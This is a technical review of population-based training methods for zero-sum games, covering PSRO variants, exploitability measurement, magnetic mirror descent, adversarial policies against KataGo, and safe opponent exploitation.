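Balduzzi and colleagues introduced rectified Nash response, which trains several agents in each iteration with effective diversity as the objective. Every agent with positive weight in the restricted equilibrium produces a new agent, which trains only against the members that its predecessor beats or ties. Balduzzi and colleagues say this encourages agents to "amplify their strengths and ignore their weaknesses".

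In the disc game, PSRO stops improving its population once a mixture of members averages to the centre, where population exploitability is zero. Rectified Nash response keeps pushing the members outwards, because it aims to find more than an unexploitable mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that a game can still have strategies worth discovering at this point, for example when players can always force a tie and finding an equilibrium is therefore trivial.

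"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games" compared rectified Nash response with PSRO and self-play on two resource-allocation games: Colonel Blotto with ten coins and three areas, and differentiable Lotto, in which players place servers on a plane to attract customers. The experiments used 1,000 games of Blotto and 500 of Lotto, and compared the final populations by their equilibrium payoffs against each other. Rectified Nash response won at every training budget tested. This is evidence that its populations beat those of the other methods, but neither comparison measured exploitability against all opponents.

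Rectified Nash response can also miss a profitable response that PSRO would find. Suppose we add a strategy X to rock-paper-scissors that beats each of the three moves by 0.1. If the population contains rock, paper and scissors, the restricted equilibrium is uniform. X earns 0.1 against it and everything else earns 0, so PSRO adds X and then stops. Rectified Nash response instead trains rock's successor against equal amounts of rock and scissors. Rock earns ½ against that mixture and X earns 0.1, so the best response is rock again. The same happens for paper and scissors, so X never joins the population.

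Balduzzi and colleagues identified a different risk, that the method can fill the population with narrow specialists if each agent has a weakness that no other agent shares. In McAleer and colleagues' tests on random matrix games, rectified Nash response beat double oracle but not anytime double oracle.

Yao and colleagues found a broader problem with measures of diversity based on the payoff table. Such measures favour agents whose results against the current opponents differ from those of existing members. Yao and colleagues' counterexample gives one player improved versions of rock, paper and scissors, which also beat the ordinary version of the same move. The player's population contains scissors, improved rock and improved paper, and the opponents found so far use only rock and paper. Two additions are possible:

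| Addition | New results against current opponents? | Payoff the population can guarantee against everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.20 |
| Half rock, half improved rock | Yes | 0.20 |
| Improved scissors | No | 0.33 |

Improved scissors gets the same results against rock and paper as ordinary scissors, so it appears to add nothing to the payoff table. It has an advantage only against an opponent who plays scissors. The other addition looks new but never does better than improved rock, which the population already has.

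Yao and colleagues' alternative, PSD-PSRO, compares policies by the moves they choose. It trains each new agent to maximise

payoff against the restricted equilibrium + λ × distance from the nearest mixture of existing members

The distance measures how differently the two policies distribute probability over moves, averaged over the situations that arise in play, and λ weights this difference. Finding the nearest mixture exactly would be slow, so the developer samples some mixtures and uses the closest one. In Leduc poker, the diversity calculation took about 8% of the running time.

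The rationale is that a policy outside the existing mixtures enlarges the set from which the population can choose, so population exploitability can't rise. But the distance doesn't say how far exploitability will fall. A policy that resigns immediately could be very different from every existing mixture and still be useless. The payoff term has to prevent such additions, and the experiments show that it can't do so if λ is too large:

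| λ in Leduc poker | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 |
| 0.1 | 0.403 |
| 0.5 | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 0.412 |
| 5 | 0.664 |

A moderate reward for diversity reduced exploitability by 40%, while the largest reward left exploitability higher than no reward did. The best value of λ, the weight on the diversity reward, also depends on the game. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with seven peaks, the best value was 2, which lowered exploitability from 0.42 to 0.03. Yao and colleagues have no method for choosing λ in advance.

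PSD-PSRO also had lower exploitability and population exploitability than the other PSRO variants Yao and colleagues tested on a payoff table of 888 StarCraft agents. They reported only win rates for Goofspiel, where PSD-PSRO won 58% of games against PSRO and 64% against rectified Nash response. Rectified Nash response also lost to PSRO.

Zhang and colleagues' estimates for 13-card Goofspiel give a less favourable picture. They combined PSD-PSRO with four rules for choosing mixtures and compared each combination with ordinary PSRO:

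| Rule for choosing the mixture | PSRO, 19.2 million steps | PSD-PSRO, 19.2 million | PSRO, 153.6 million | PSD-PSRO, 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| α-Rank | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

Rewarding diversity made the early populations worse under all four rules. By the end it had helped under every rule except the restricted equilibrium, which Yao and colleagues had used. Some of these differences are within the error of the estimates. The clearest improvement is with uniform mixtures, but the result is still about three times as exploitable as Global PSRO's.

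Zhang and colleagues also trained some of Global PSRO's candidates with a small reward for diversity, then selected among the candidates by estimated population exploitability as before. This helped most in Leduc poker, with smaller or inconsistent gains in other games. Candidates that were different but useless did little harm because the selection step could reject them.

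## How exploitable are the agents that these methods produce?

An agent's exploitability is how much an exact best response wins against it. Rudolph and colleagues measured this in five games much larger than the usual test games. PSRO did badly in most of them. The least exploitable agents came from ordinary policy gradient methods, which train one network by self-play and make well-rewarded moves more likely. In Go, exact best responses are too hard to compute, but trained adversaries have beaten self-play programs that are far stronger than any human.

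### Exact best responses

Hidden information makes best responses hard to compute, because a player must choose the same move in every position that looks the same to them. Rudolph and colleagues' software handles this in three steps:

1. It turns the agent's policy into a list with one number for each sequence of the agent's own moves. The number is the probability that the agent makes all the moves in that sequence when it has the opportunity.
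2. It combines this list with the rules of the game to find what each sequence of the opponent's moves would earn.
3. It works backwards from the end of the game and picks the opponent's best move in each information state.

Repeating this for the other seat gives both best responses. The sum of their payoffs is NashConv, and half of NashConv is exploitability. The lists are about a thousand times smaller than the game tree. On a machine with 256 GB of memory, each best response took 11 to 47 seconds, while OpenSpiel's program ran out of memory on all five games.

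### Trained adversaries

In larger games, researchers train an adversary against the frozen agent. Apart from sampling error, the adversary's average winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, so an adversary that wins nothing is only weak evidence that the agent is hard to exploit.

*Approximate exploitability* tested how much exploitability such adversaries miss by having them attack weak strategies whose NashConv is known. Its adversary combines a neural network with a tree search that can use the agent's policy. In poker, the paper also tried local best response, an older method that searches a few moves ahead and then uses a hand-written rule.

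| Strategy attacked | NashConv | Found by trained adversary | Found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, random moves | 4.74 | 86% | |
| Leduc poker, trained agent | 4.78 | 93% | |
| Liar's Dice, random moves | 1.56 | 94% | |
| No-limit hold'em, random moves | 8.80 | 99% | 65% |
| No-limit hold'em, always call | 2.33 | 69% | 99% |

The hold'em experiments allowed only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. Each method missed about a third of the exploitability of a very simple strategy. Local best response did well against the player who always calls because it uses a hand-written rule that assumes the opponent will do so.

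Every adversary gives a lower bound on an agent's exploitability, so the largest bound is the most informative. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) trained ten adversaries for each seat and kept the best one. They warn that these bounds are comparable only between agents whose adversaries received the same amount of training.

### Matches and ratings

A match result measures how an agent does against one opponent, which may not exploit its weaknesses. The trained Leduc agent in the table has a NashConv of 4.78, so best responses would win 2.39 per game from it on average. It is slightly more exploitable than random play, but a nearly exact equilibrium strategy won only 0.72 per game from it.

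Two evenly matched agents can also differ greatly in exploitability. Holeček and Lisý's method learns a model of the game, then trains agents partly on games simulated with that model. On 13-card Goofspiel, its best agents lost about half as much to trained adversaries as agents trained without the model did, although head-to-head win rates did not differ.

The same caution applies to victories over people. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained to play a real-time strategy game with plain policy gradient self-play. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These results are good evidence that it plays better than people do, but they don't establish an upper bound on how much a dedicated adversary could win against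 it.

In chess and Go, even an exact exploitability figure would be of little use. A strong program with one losing line of play can be as exploitable as one that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. *Approximate exploitability* therefore suggests also measuring how much training an adversary needs to beat the program.

### Seven algorithms on five games

Rudolph and colleagues wanted to know whether methods designed for games with hidden information really beat general-purpose policy gradients. Earlier papers had mostly measured exploitability in small games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information states, and relied on matches in larger ones. The new benchmarks were:

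| Game | Information states | Value to first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex, 3-by-3 | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3-by-3 | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

In the four board games, players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries to play in an occupied cell chooses again in the ordinary versions and loses the turn in the abrupt ones.

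The seven algorithms represent several approaches:

- Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) adapts fictitious play to neural networks.
- PSRO adapts double oracle.
- ESCHER adapts counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which runs a no-regret learner at every information state and is the standard way to solve games that fit in memory.
- Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) uses self-play with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.
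- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), phasic policy gradient (PPG) and magnetic mirror descent (MMD) are the general-purpose policy gradient methods.

For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, with three random seeds each. They mostly generated these combinations by multiplying default values by random powers of 2. Across all algorithms and games, this took 5,250 training runs of 10 million steps each. They then reran the five best combinations for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because a combination can rank among the best partly by luck. In total, the study used over 345,000 hours of processor time.

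MMD, PPO and PPG produced the least exploitable agents overall and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. Matches between the best agents gave a similar ranking. Across the five games, MMD won between 0.28 and 0.49 per game from PSRO and between 0.09 and 0.30 from NFSP, while its results against PPO and PPG were within 0.03 of even.

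PSRO was largely uncompetitive too. For four of the games, Rudolph and colleagues report how its exploitability varied across settings. They also repeated the search with 20 times as much training for each best response, in case the original responses were too weak:

| Game | Best tenth of settings, at most | Median setting | Best tenth with longer training, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
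| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The maximum exploitability is 1. For comparison, MMD's estimated exploitability after 10 million steps was about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. Training each new policy for longer made PSRO worse, perhaps because a fixed budget then allows fewer additions to the population.

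PSRO succeeded only in Dark Hex, where several combinations of settings found an exact equilibrium with some seeds and failed with others. The first player in this game has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so a single good best response can be enough. The other three board games have values strictly between a draw and a win. They have no dice or cards, so two deterministic strategies would always produce the same win, loss or draw, and at least one player therefore has to randomise at equilibrium. The version of PSRO in the study trains best responses with deep Q-learning, which picks the move with the highest estimated value, so it has to randomise by mixing many deterministic agents.

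Training each response better might not have been enough. Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play with exact best responses and no neural networks. After 512 iterations, its exploitability was still 0.10 in phantom tic-tac-toe, 0.19 in abrupt dark Hex and 0.29 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe. A variant of CFR reached about 0.001 or lower in all three games.

### How magnetic mirror descent works

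The success of self-play is surprising, because plain gradient steps spiral away from equilibrium in matching pennies. MMD prevents this by pulling each player towards a fixed policy ρ, called the magnet. If πₜ is the current policy, the next one is the policy π that maximises

average of q(a) under π − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

- The first term is the expected payoff, where q(a) is the estimated value of move a. Alone, it would put all the probability on the best-looking move.
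- The second term penalises distance from the magnet, and α sets the strength of the pull.
- The third term penalises distance from the current policy, so that one update can't change the policy too much. A larger step size η allows larger changes.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(π, ρ) is the sum of π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)) over all moves a, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

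For a single decision, the maximisation has an exact solution. The new probability of move a is proportional to

[πₜ(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1+αη))

With α = 0, this is the multiplicative weights update from the proof of the minimax theorem. The magnet adds a factor that favours moves with high probability under ρ, and the outer exponent shrinks the accumulated differences between moves.

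Matching pennies shows the effect on cycling. Let the magnet play heads and tails equally often. Close to the equilibrium, each simultaneous update multiplies the squared distance from it by

(1 + η²) / (1 + αη)²

The numerator is the outward drift of plain gradient steps, and the denominator comes from the magnet. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the players' distance from the equilibrium after 100 steps is 0.23 times its starting value, compared with 1.64 times without the magnet. For small steps, the drift is proportional to η² and the magnet's pull to αη, so the players approach the equilibrium whenever α is more than about half of η.

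The magnet also changes where the players end up, unless it is itself an equilibrium strategy. In the rock-paper-scissors game with unequal stakes, the unexploitable strategy is (¼, ½, ¼). A uniform magnet draws the players away from it:

| α | Rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37, 0.39, 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.29, 0.49, 0.22 | 0.065 |
| 0.05 | 0.26, 0.50, 0.24 | 0.017 |

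Such a resting point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better moves more often but sometimes still choose worse ones. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) introduced MMD and proved that it converges to these equilibria exponentially fast. Getting closer to an unexploitable strategy requires a smaller α, which weakens the protection against cycling unless the steps get smaller too.

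Developers can therefore reduce α gradually during training, but the speed matters. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes this problem in Ataraxos, an agent for the board game Stratego. If the regularisation weakened too slowly, the agent's play remained underdeveloped. If it weakened too fast, the agent improved rapidly at first, but its moves became too predictable, which stalled its learning and often made it easy to exploit.

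Like MMD, PPO and PPG limit the size of each update. Both can also include a bonus for entropy, the unpredictability of the agent's moves. With a uniform magnet, MMD's second term has the same effect as this bonus. In Rudolph and colleagues' experiments, entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, but seven popular software libraries set the coefficient between 0 and 0.01 by default. PPO may have looked bad in earlier comparisons because researchers ran it with too little regularisation.

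### R-NaD and Stratego

R-NaD came before MMD and deals with the bias by moving the reference policy. It subtracts the penalty from the players' rewards in a way that keeps the game zero-sum, trains until the policy settles, uses the result as the new reference, and repeats. In the game with unequal stakes, starting from a uniform reference with α = 0.2, exploitability falls to 0.065 in the first round, 0.013 in the second and 0.008 in the third. Holeček and Lisý note that R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, though the proof assumes exact updates rather than neural networks.

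DeepMind used R-NaD to train DeepNash for Stratego, a game with about 10⁵³⁵ possible states in which players hide the identities of their pieces. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash ranked third among players on the Gravon platform and won nearly every match against earlier Stratego programs. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes Vincent de Boer, a co-author and former world champion, who expected DeepNash to do very well at the World Championship. This was a striking result in 2022 for self-play without a population or search. But match results don't measure exploitability, and measuring it exactly would require an exact best response, which is impossible to compute in a game of this size.

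### Would newer versions of PSRO do better?

Rudolph and colleagues note several limits to their results. Four of the five games are similar. They tested only the original versions of PSRO and NFSP, not the dozens of variants. They stopped at 10 million steps, although early experiments suggested that every algorithm was still improving at that point. Good settings for PSRO may lie outside the range they searched. Sokota, a co-author, helped invent MMD, and the group acknowledges that readers should scrutinise how it tuned the methods it expected to lose.

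The results for newer variants don't answer these objections, because the experiments were so different. Zhang and colleagues found that Global PSRO's populations were much less exploitable than those of PSRO, but they compared it only with other PSRO methods. They trained best responses with PPO instead of deep Q-learning, and ran the largest experiment for 153.6 million steps. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that PSRO spends most of its running time playing the games needed to fill in the payoff table. Their variant skips these games and trains against a limited window of strategies, which made it significantly less exploitable than existing methods in their tests.

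It is tempting to compare results on 13-card Goofspiel, since Holeček and Lisý used it as well. They measured NashConv with trained adversaries after 30,000 training batches:

| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5-by-5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| R-NaD | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| MMD with a learned model | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| R-NaD with a learned model | 0.17 | 1.17 |

Halving R-NaD's 0.36 gives 0.18, close to the 0.19 that Zhang and colleagues report for ordinary PSRO. But the adversaries in the two papers had different training budgets, so the similarity means little. R-NaD's figure is also for a single policy, while PSRO's is for the best mixture that an evaluator could find in a population.

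The table shows that the ranking of MMD and R-NaD depends on the game. R-NaD was clearly ahead on Goofspiel, while MMD's small lead on Battleship was within the variation between runs. Holeček and Lisý used the same general settings for MMD in every game, so tuning might change the order.

A fair test would run Global PSRO and other recent variants alongside well-tuned PPO and MMD, on games where exact best responses can be computed. Every method should get the same number of tuning runs and steps of play, including the steps PSRO methods use to fill payoff tables and evaluate candidates. PSRO's best responses should come from PPO, so that the comparison isn't partly between PPO and deep Q-learning. The test should also measure the exploitability of the mixture each method recommends, because population exploitability assumes that the best mixture has already been found. Researchers could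 convert the recommended mixture into a single policy, as Kuhn's theorem allows, and evaluate it with Rudolph and colleagues' software.

### Adversaries against superhuman Go programs

Go has too many positions to compute an exact best response, but adversaries can still reveal large weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search. The amount of search before each move is measured in visits, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

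The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game against a strong version and learn little, training started with older, weaker versions of KataGo, then moved to stronger ones and later to versions with more search.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until passing was safe, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

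A second adversary, trained against this patched version, found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often this estimate drops only one move before the capture. This cyclic adversary was trained with 14% as much computation as KataGo and won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, KataGo's exploitability at this setting is therefore at least about 0.95 out of 1.

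KataGo lost less often with more search, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

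The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats human amateurs, yet amateurs beat the adversary, so the three form a cycle. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. The adversary isn't a skilled player overall, so strong programs might still rank consistently against one another, but such a ranking would not have revealed KataGo's weakness.

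### Can training remove the weakness?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the existing adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one. The first was KataGo's continuing training on cyclic positions. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, to test whether the local patches caused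 KataGo to misjudge large rings.

| Program attacked | Adversary's strategy | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine-round arms race | Cyclic, final adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine-round arms race | Cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
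| After nine-round arms race | Cyclic, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which was new, gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules against repetition then stop it from recapturing.

The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversary in the arms race experiment almost always lost once the program searched more, and its training levelled off at that point. But it won 81% of games at 512 visits, where KataGo is still superhuman, using less than 5% as much computation as the program it attacked. The successive cyclic attacks look similar to people, who can easily learn to defend against all of them, but the networks learned to stop each version without learning the general idea.

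The arms race resembles double oracle, which is guaranteed to finish only because a finite game has a limited number of responses to add. Go has so many possible responses that nine rounds make little difference. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

In Go, as in chess, an unexploitable strategy doesn't need to randomise, unlike in the hidden-information games. KataGo is exploitable because its network misjudges positions that rarely arise when it plays itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because the transformer had the same weakness and a program has little reason to explore against an opponent with identical habits. They suggest that PSRO or DeepNash's training method might discover such attacks and teach the agent to resist them, but they did not test either. DeepNash's regularisation stops two learners from cycling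 and keeps their moves varied, but that variety may not be enough to produce a large ring of stones by chance. In Laser Tag, Czempin and Gleave's population training delayed adversaries but did not stop them.

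## When is the least exploitable strategy the wrong goal?

The least exploitable strategy protects a player against every opponent, but it may win little from opponents who play badly. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform mixture earns an average of 0 per game against someone who always plays rock, while paper earns 1.

The uniform mixture does no better against anyone else. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) note in *Best of Both Worlds* that an equilibrium strategy never wins anything in a symmetric game if it gives every pure strategy some probability. Every pure strategy is then a best response to it and earns 0, so every opponent breaks even on average. The mixture (¼, ½, ¼) in the game with unequal stakes has the same property. An equilibrium strategy can profit only when opponents choose a pure strategy that it never plays.

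### What exploiting an opponent costs

Suppose a player suspects the opponent always plays rock. The simplest response is to play paper with probability λ and the uniform mixture the rest of the time. This earns an expected λ against rock, but an opponent who switches to scissors wins the same amount from the player, so each point of expected gain adds a point of exploitability.

The player can get a better deal by choosing the probabilities directly. With probabilities r, p and s for rock, paper and scissors, the payoff against rock is

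p − s = (p − r) + (r − s)

The first bracket is what scissors wins from the player, and the second is what paper wins. If the exploitability is ε, neither bracket can exceed ε, so the gain is at most 2ε. The player reaches this limit by moving probability from scissors to paper and leaving rock unchanged. Rock defends against scissors, and the simple mixture needlessly gives up some of rock's probability. Once scissors has no probability left, at ε = 1/3, any further increase in paper must come from rock, and each extra point of exploitability then adds only half a point of gain.

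| Exploitability | Gain from mixing uniform and paper | Best possible gain | Best rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/6, 5/6, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

### Does reaching an equilibrium master the game?

Balduzzi and colleagues argue that a population needs more than an equilibrium mixture to master a game, and give two examples.

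The first compares two populations in the disc game. One has three agents halfway between the centre and the edge, spaced a third of a turn apart, and the other has three agents at the edge in the same directions. Each population has an unexploitable mixture, so they tie at equilibrium. But against an opponent who always plays the edge version of rock, the edge version of paper wins 0.87 per game and the halfway version wins only 0.43. The equilibrium payoff between the populations doesn't reflect this difference.

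In the second example, the players get an extra move that always ties. If PSRO's population started with that move, PSRO would stop immediately and have no way to beat someone who always plays rock.

Rectified Nash response is meant for such cases, but a population of good exploiters is useful only to a player who can tell which one to use. For example, the outer paper loses as much against scissors as it wins against rock.

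### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a strategy for a player who has a model of the opponent but doesn't fully trust it. They change the game so that, with probability q, the opponent must follow the model, and otherwise may play anything. The player doesn't see which case applies. The player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. At q = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at q = 1 it is a best response to the model.

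In a symmetric game, the restricted response maximises

q × payoff against the model − (1 − q) × exploitability

Johanson and colleagues proved that if q is above 0, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the response does. Such a strategy would have a higher total, but the response already maximises that total.

If the model always plays rock, the response is uniform for q below 1/3, plays rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3 for q between 1/3 and 2/3, and always plays paper for q above 2/3. A small increase in q past 2/3 therefore raises exploitability from 1/3 to 1. Because q alone doesn't limit exploitability, the developer should check the exploitability of the response.

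Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the size of each bet is fixed. They built a model of each opposing program, usually from 5 million observed hands, and solved a simplified version of the game. They chose q so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 millibets per hand in the simplified game. (A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 per hand.) The table shows winnings in the full game against five of the programs, when the model was of the right opponent:

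| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Restricted response | Best response to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 |
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 |

The best responses did badly against other opponents. The best response to A60 lost to all seven other programs in the test and averaged −142 over all eight opponents, even including its 2,170 against A60. The restricted response to A60 averaged 78, compared with 56 for the near-equilibrium program.

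Even with this protection, the restricted response averaged only 7 against the seven opponents other than A60, while the near-equilibrium program averaged 51. A developer who prepared for A60 and then met a different program would usually have done better without the model.

A player can reduce this risk by preparing several responses and learning which one works. Johanson and colleagues gave a learning algorithm four restricted responses and ran matches of 1,000 hands against two competition programs that they had not modelled. The algorithm won more than the near-equilibrium program, but it did poorly when it chose among four best responses instead.

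### Checking a response before playing it

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses restricted responses in an agent that learns about its opponent during a match. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions. It changes its model of the opponent only when a statistical test shows that an action's frequency differs clearly from equilibrium. It then computes restricted responses for different values of q, starting from the current one, and calculates the exact exploitability of each complete strategy. It plays a response only if its exploitability is within a limit set by the developer.

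A mistaken model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but it can't make the agent more exploitable than the budget allows. In Leduc poker, the agent's exploitability was 0.15 chips per hand. A comparison agent that used the same model and the same q, but mixed a best response with the equilibrium strategy, had an exploitability of 2.04, almost 14 times the budget. As in rock-paper-scissors, exploiting an opponent by mixing in a best response makes the agent itself much more exploitable.

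Moderately exploiting an opponent can make a strategy only slightly more exploitable itself. Against one opponent with a strong tendency to deviate from equilibrium, Li and Huang found that setting q = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. The trade-off varied a lot between opponents, which is a reason to choose q during play.

The method requires an exact best response for every candidate, so it works only in games small enough for that calculation. It also requires evidence of a weakness, and in a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the agent had confirmed one. The budget applies to each hand, so expected losses can add up over a long match if the opponent learns to exploit the agent.

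### Can a player exploit without risking a loss?

In a repeated game, a player can risk the value that the opponent has already given away. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) uses this idea to exploit opponents while still guaranteeing the value of the game in expectation. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) explains that these opportunities come from "gift strategies", which do worse than the value of the game against some equilibrium strategy.

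Suppose we add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors, resigning, which loses 1 to each of the other three and ties with itself. A player who uses the uniform mixture of rock, paper and scissors earns 1, called a gift, whenever the opponent resigns. After one gift, the player can play paper in the next game, which risks at most 1. If the opponent plays scissors, the player's expected total is still 0. The player can keep a running balance of gifts. In each game, the player can then consider only strategies whose exploitability is no larger than the balance, and choose the one that does best against a model of the opponent.

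Lucky wins don't count towards the balance. Suppose a player uses the uniform mixture in the first game and, after a win, plays paper in the second. An opponent who knows this rule replies with scissors. The first game is worth 0 on average, but the player wins it a third of the time and then loses 1 in the second, so the expected total is −1/3.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move breaks even against the uniform mixture. A player who insists on zero risk must therefore play uniformly in every game, even if the opponent has played rock a thousand times in a row. Müller and colleagues also point out that Ganzfried and Sandholm's guarantee covers only safety, not how much the player will win from a weak opponent.

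Müller and colleagues showed that a player who accepts the risk of a small total loss can exploit a weak opponent. Their algorithm mixes an equilibrium strategy with a no-regret learner, which starts with a tiny weight. When the equilibrium strategy has done sufficiently worse than some alternative, the algorithm restarts the learner and doubles its weight. In rock-paper-scissors, the algorithm's expected loss is at most 2 points, however long the match lasts. Against an opponent with a fixed weakness, its winnings eventually grow in proportion to the number of games.

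The algorithm can take a long time to adapt to an opponent. In a million-game match against one who always plays rock, its settings imply that it would take roughly 230,000 games to abandon the uniform mixture completely. The full guarantee also requires an equilibrium strategy that uses every move. If the equilibrium strategy leaves some moves out, the loss is still limited, but the algorithm may miss opportunities that depend on those moves.

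These results weaken the objection to max-min play in long matches. If we treat the whole match as one game, the adaptive player's worst-case total is within 2 points of the best possible, so it is almost unexploitable, and it still beats weak opponents. Much of the conflict between safety and exploitation comes from requiring safety in each individual game.

### Training one agent to respond to any mixture

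The methods so far compute new responses after the opponent has revealed something. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (Liu, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) instead extends NeuPL by training one network to respond to any mixture of the strategies in a population. In some training games, the opponent comes from a mixture with random weights. The network receives those weights as input and learns to do as well as possible against that mixture.

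At test time, a player can enter a belief about the opponent. If the player has no particular belief, it enters equal weights and the network infers which opponent it faces. This "uninformed" agent bases its moves on what it has seen, without retraining during a game.

In five-card Goofspiel, agents that received the correct weights earned almost as much as exact best responses. The uninformed agent did only about as well as the population's equilibrium mixture. In the second test, running-with-scissors, two players move around a grid and collect rock, paper and scissors before a confrontation. There, the uninformed agent did much better than the equilibrium mixture because it could watch the opponent before deciding what to collect. The equilibrium mixture draws one agent at the start and keeps it for the whole game.

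This flexibility lacks the worst-case guarantee of a restricted response. The network learns to exploit mixtures of its own population, and an outside opponent may behave differently from all of them. Liu and colleagues tested this with a second, independently trained population. Early in a game, the agent tended to identify these opponents with similar members of its own population, but it struggled in the few games that lasted longer. Acting on a confident but wrong belief about the opponent is as dangerous as playing a best response to the wrong model.

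### Do unexploitable strategies win anyway?

Rudolph and colleagues defend low exploitability on practical grounds, observing that in complex games, agents with low but positive exploitability tend to beat real opponents reliably. A plausible reason is that complex games, unlike rock-paper-scissors, offer many chances to make mistakes that an equilibrium strategy punishes automatically. In their experiments, the least exploitable agents also generally won their matches.

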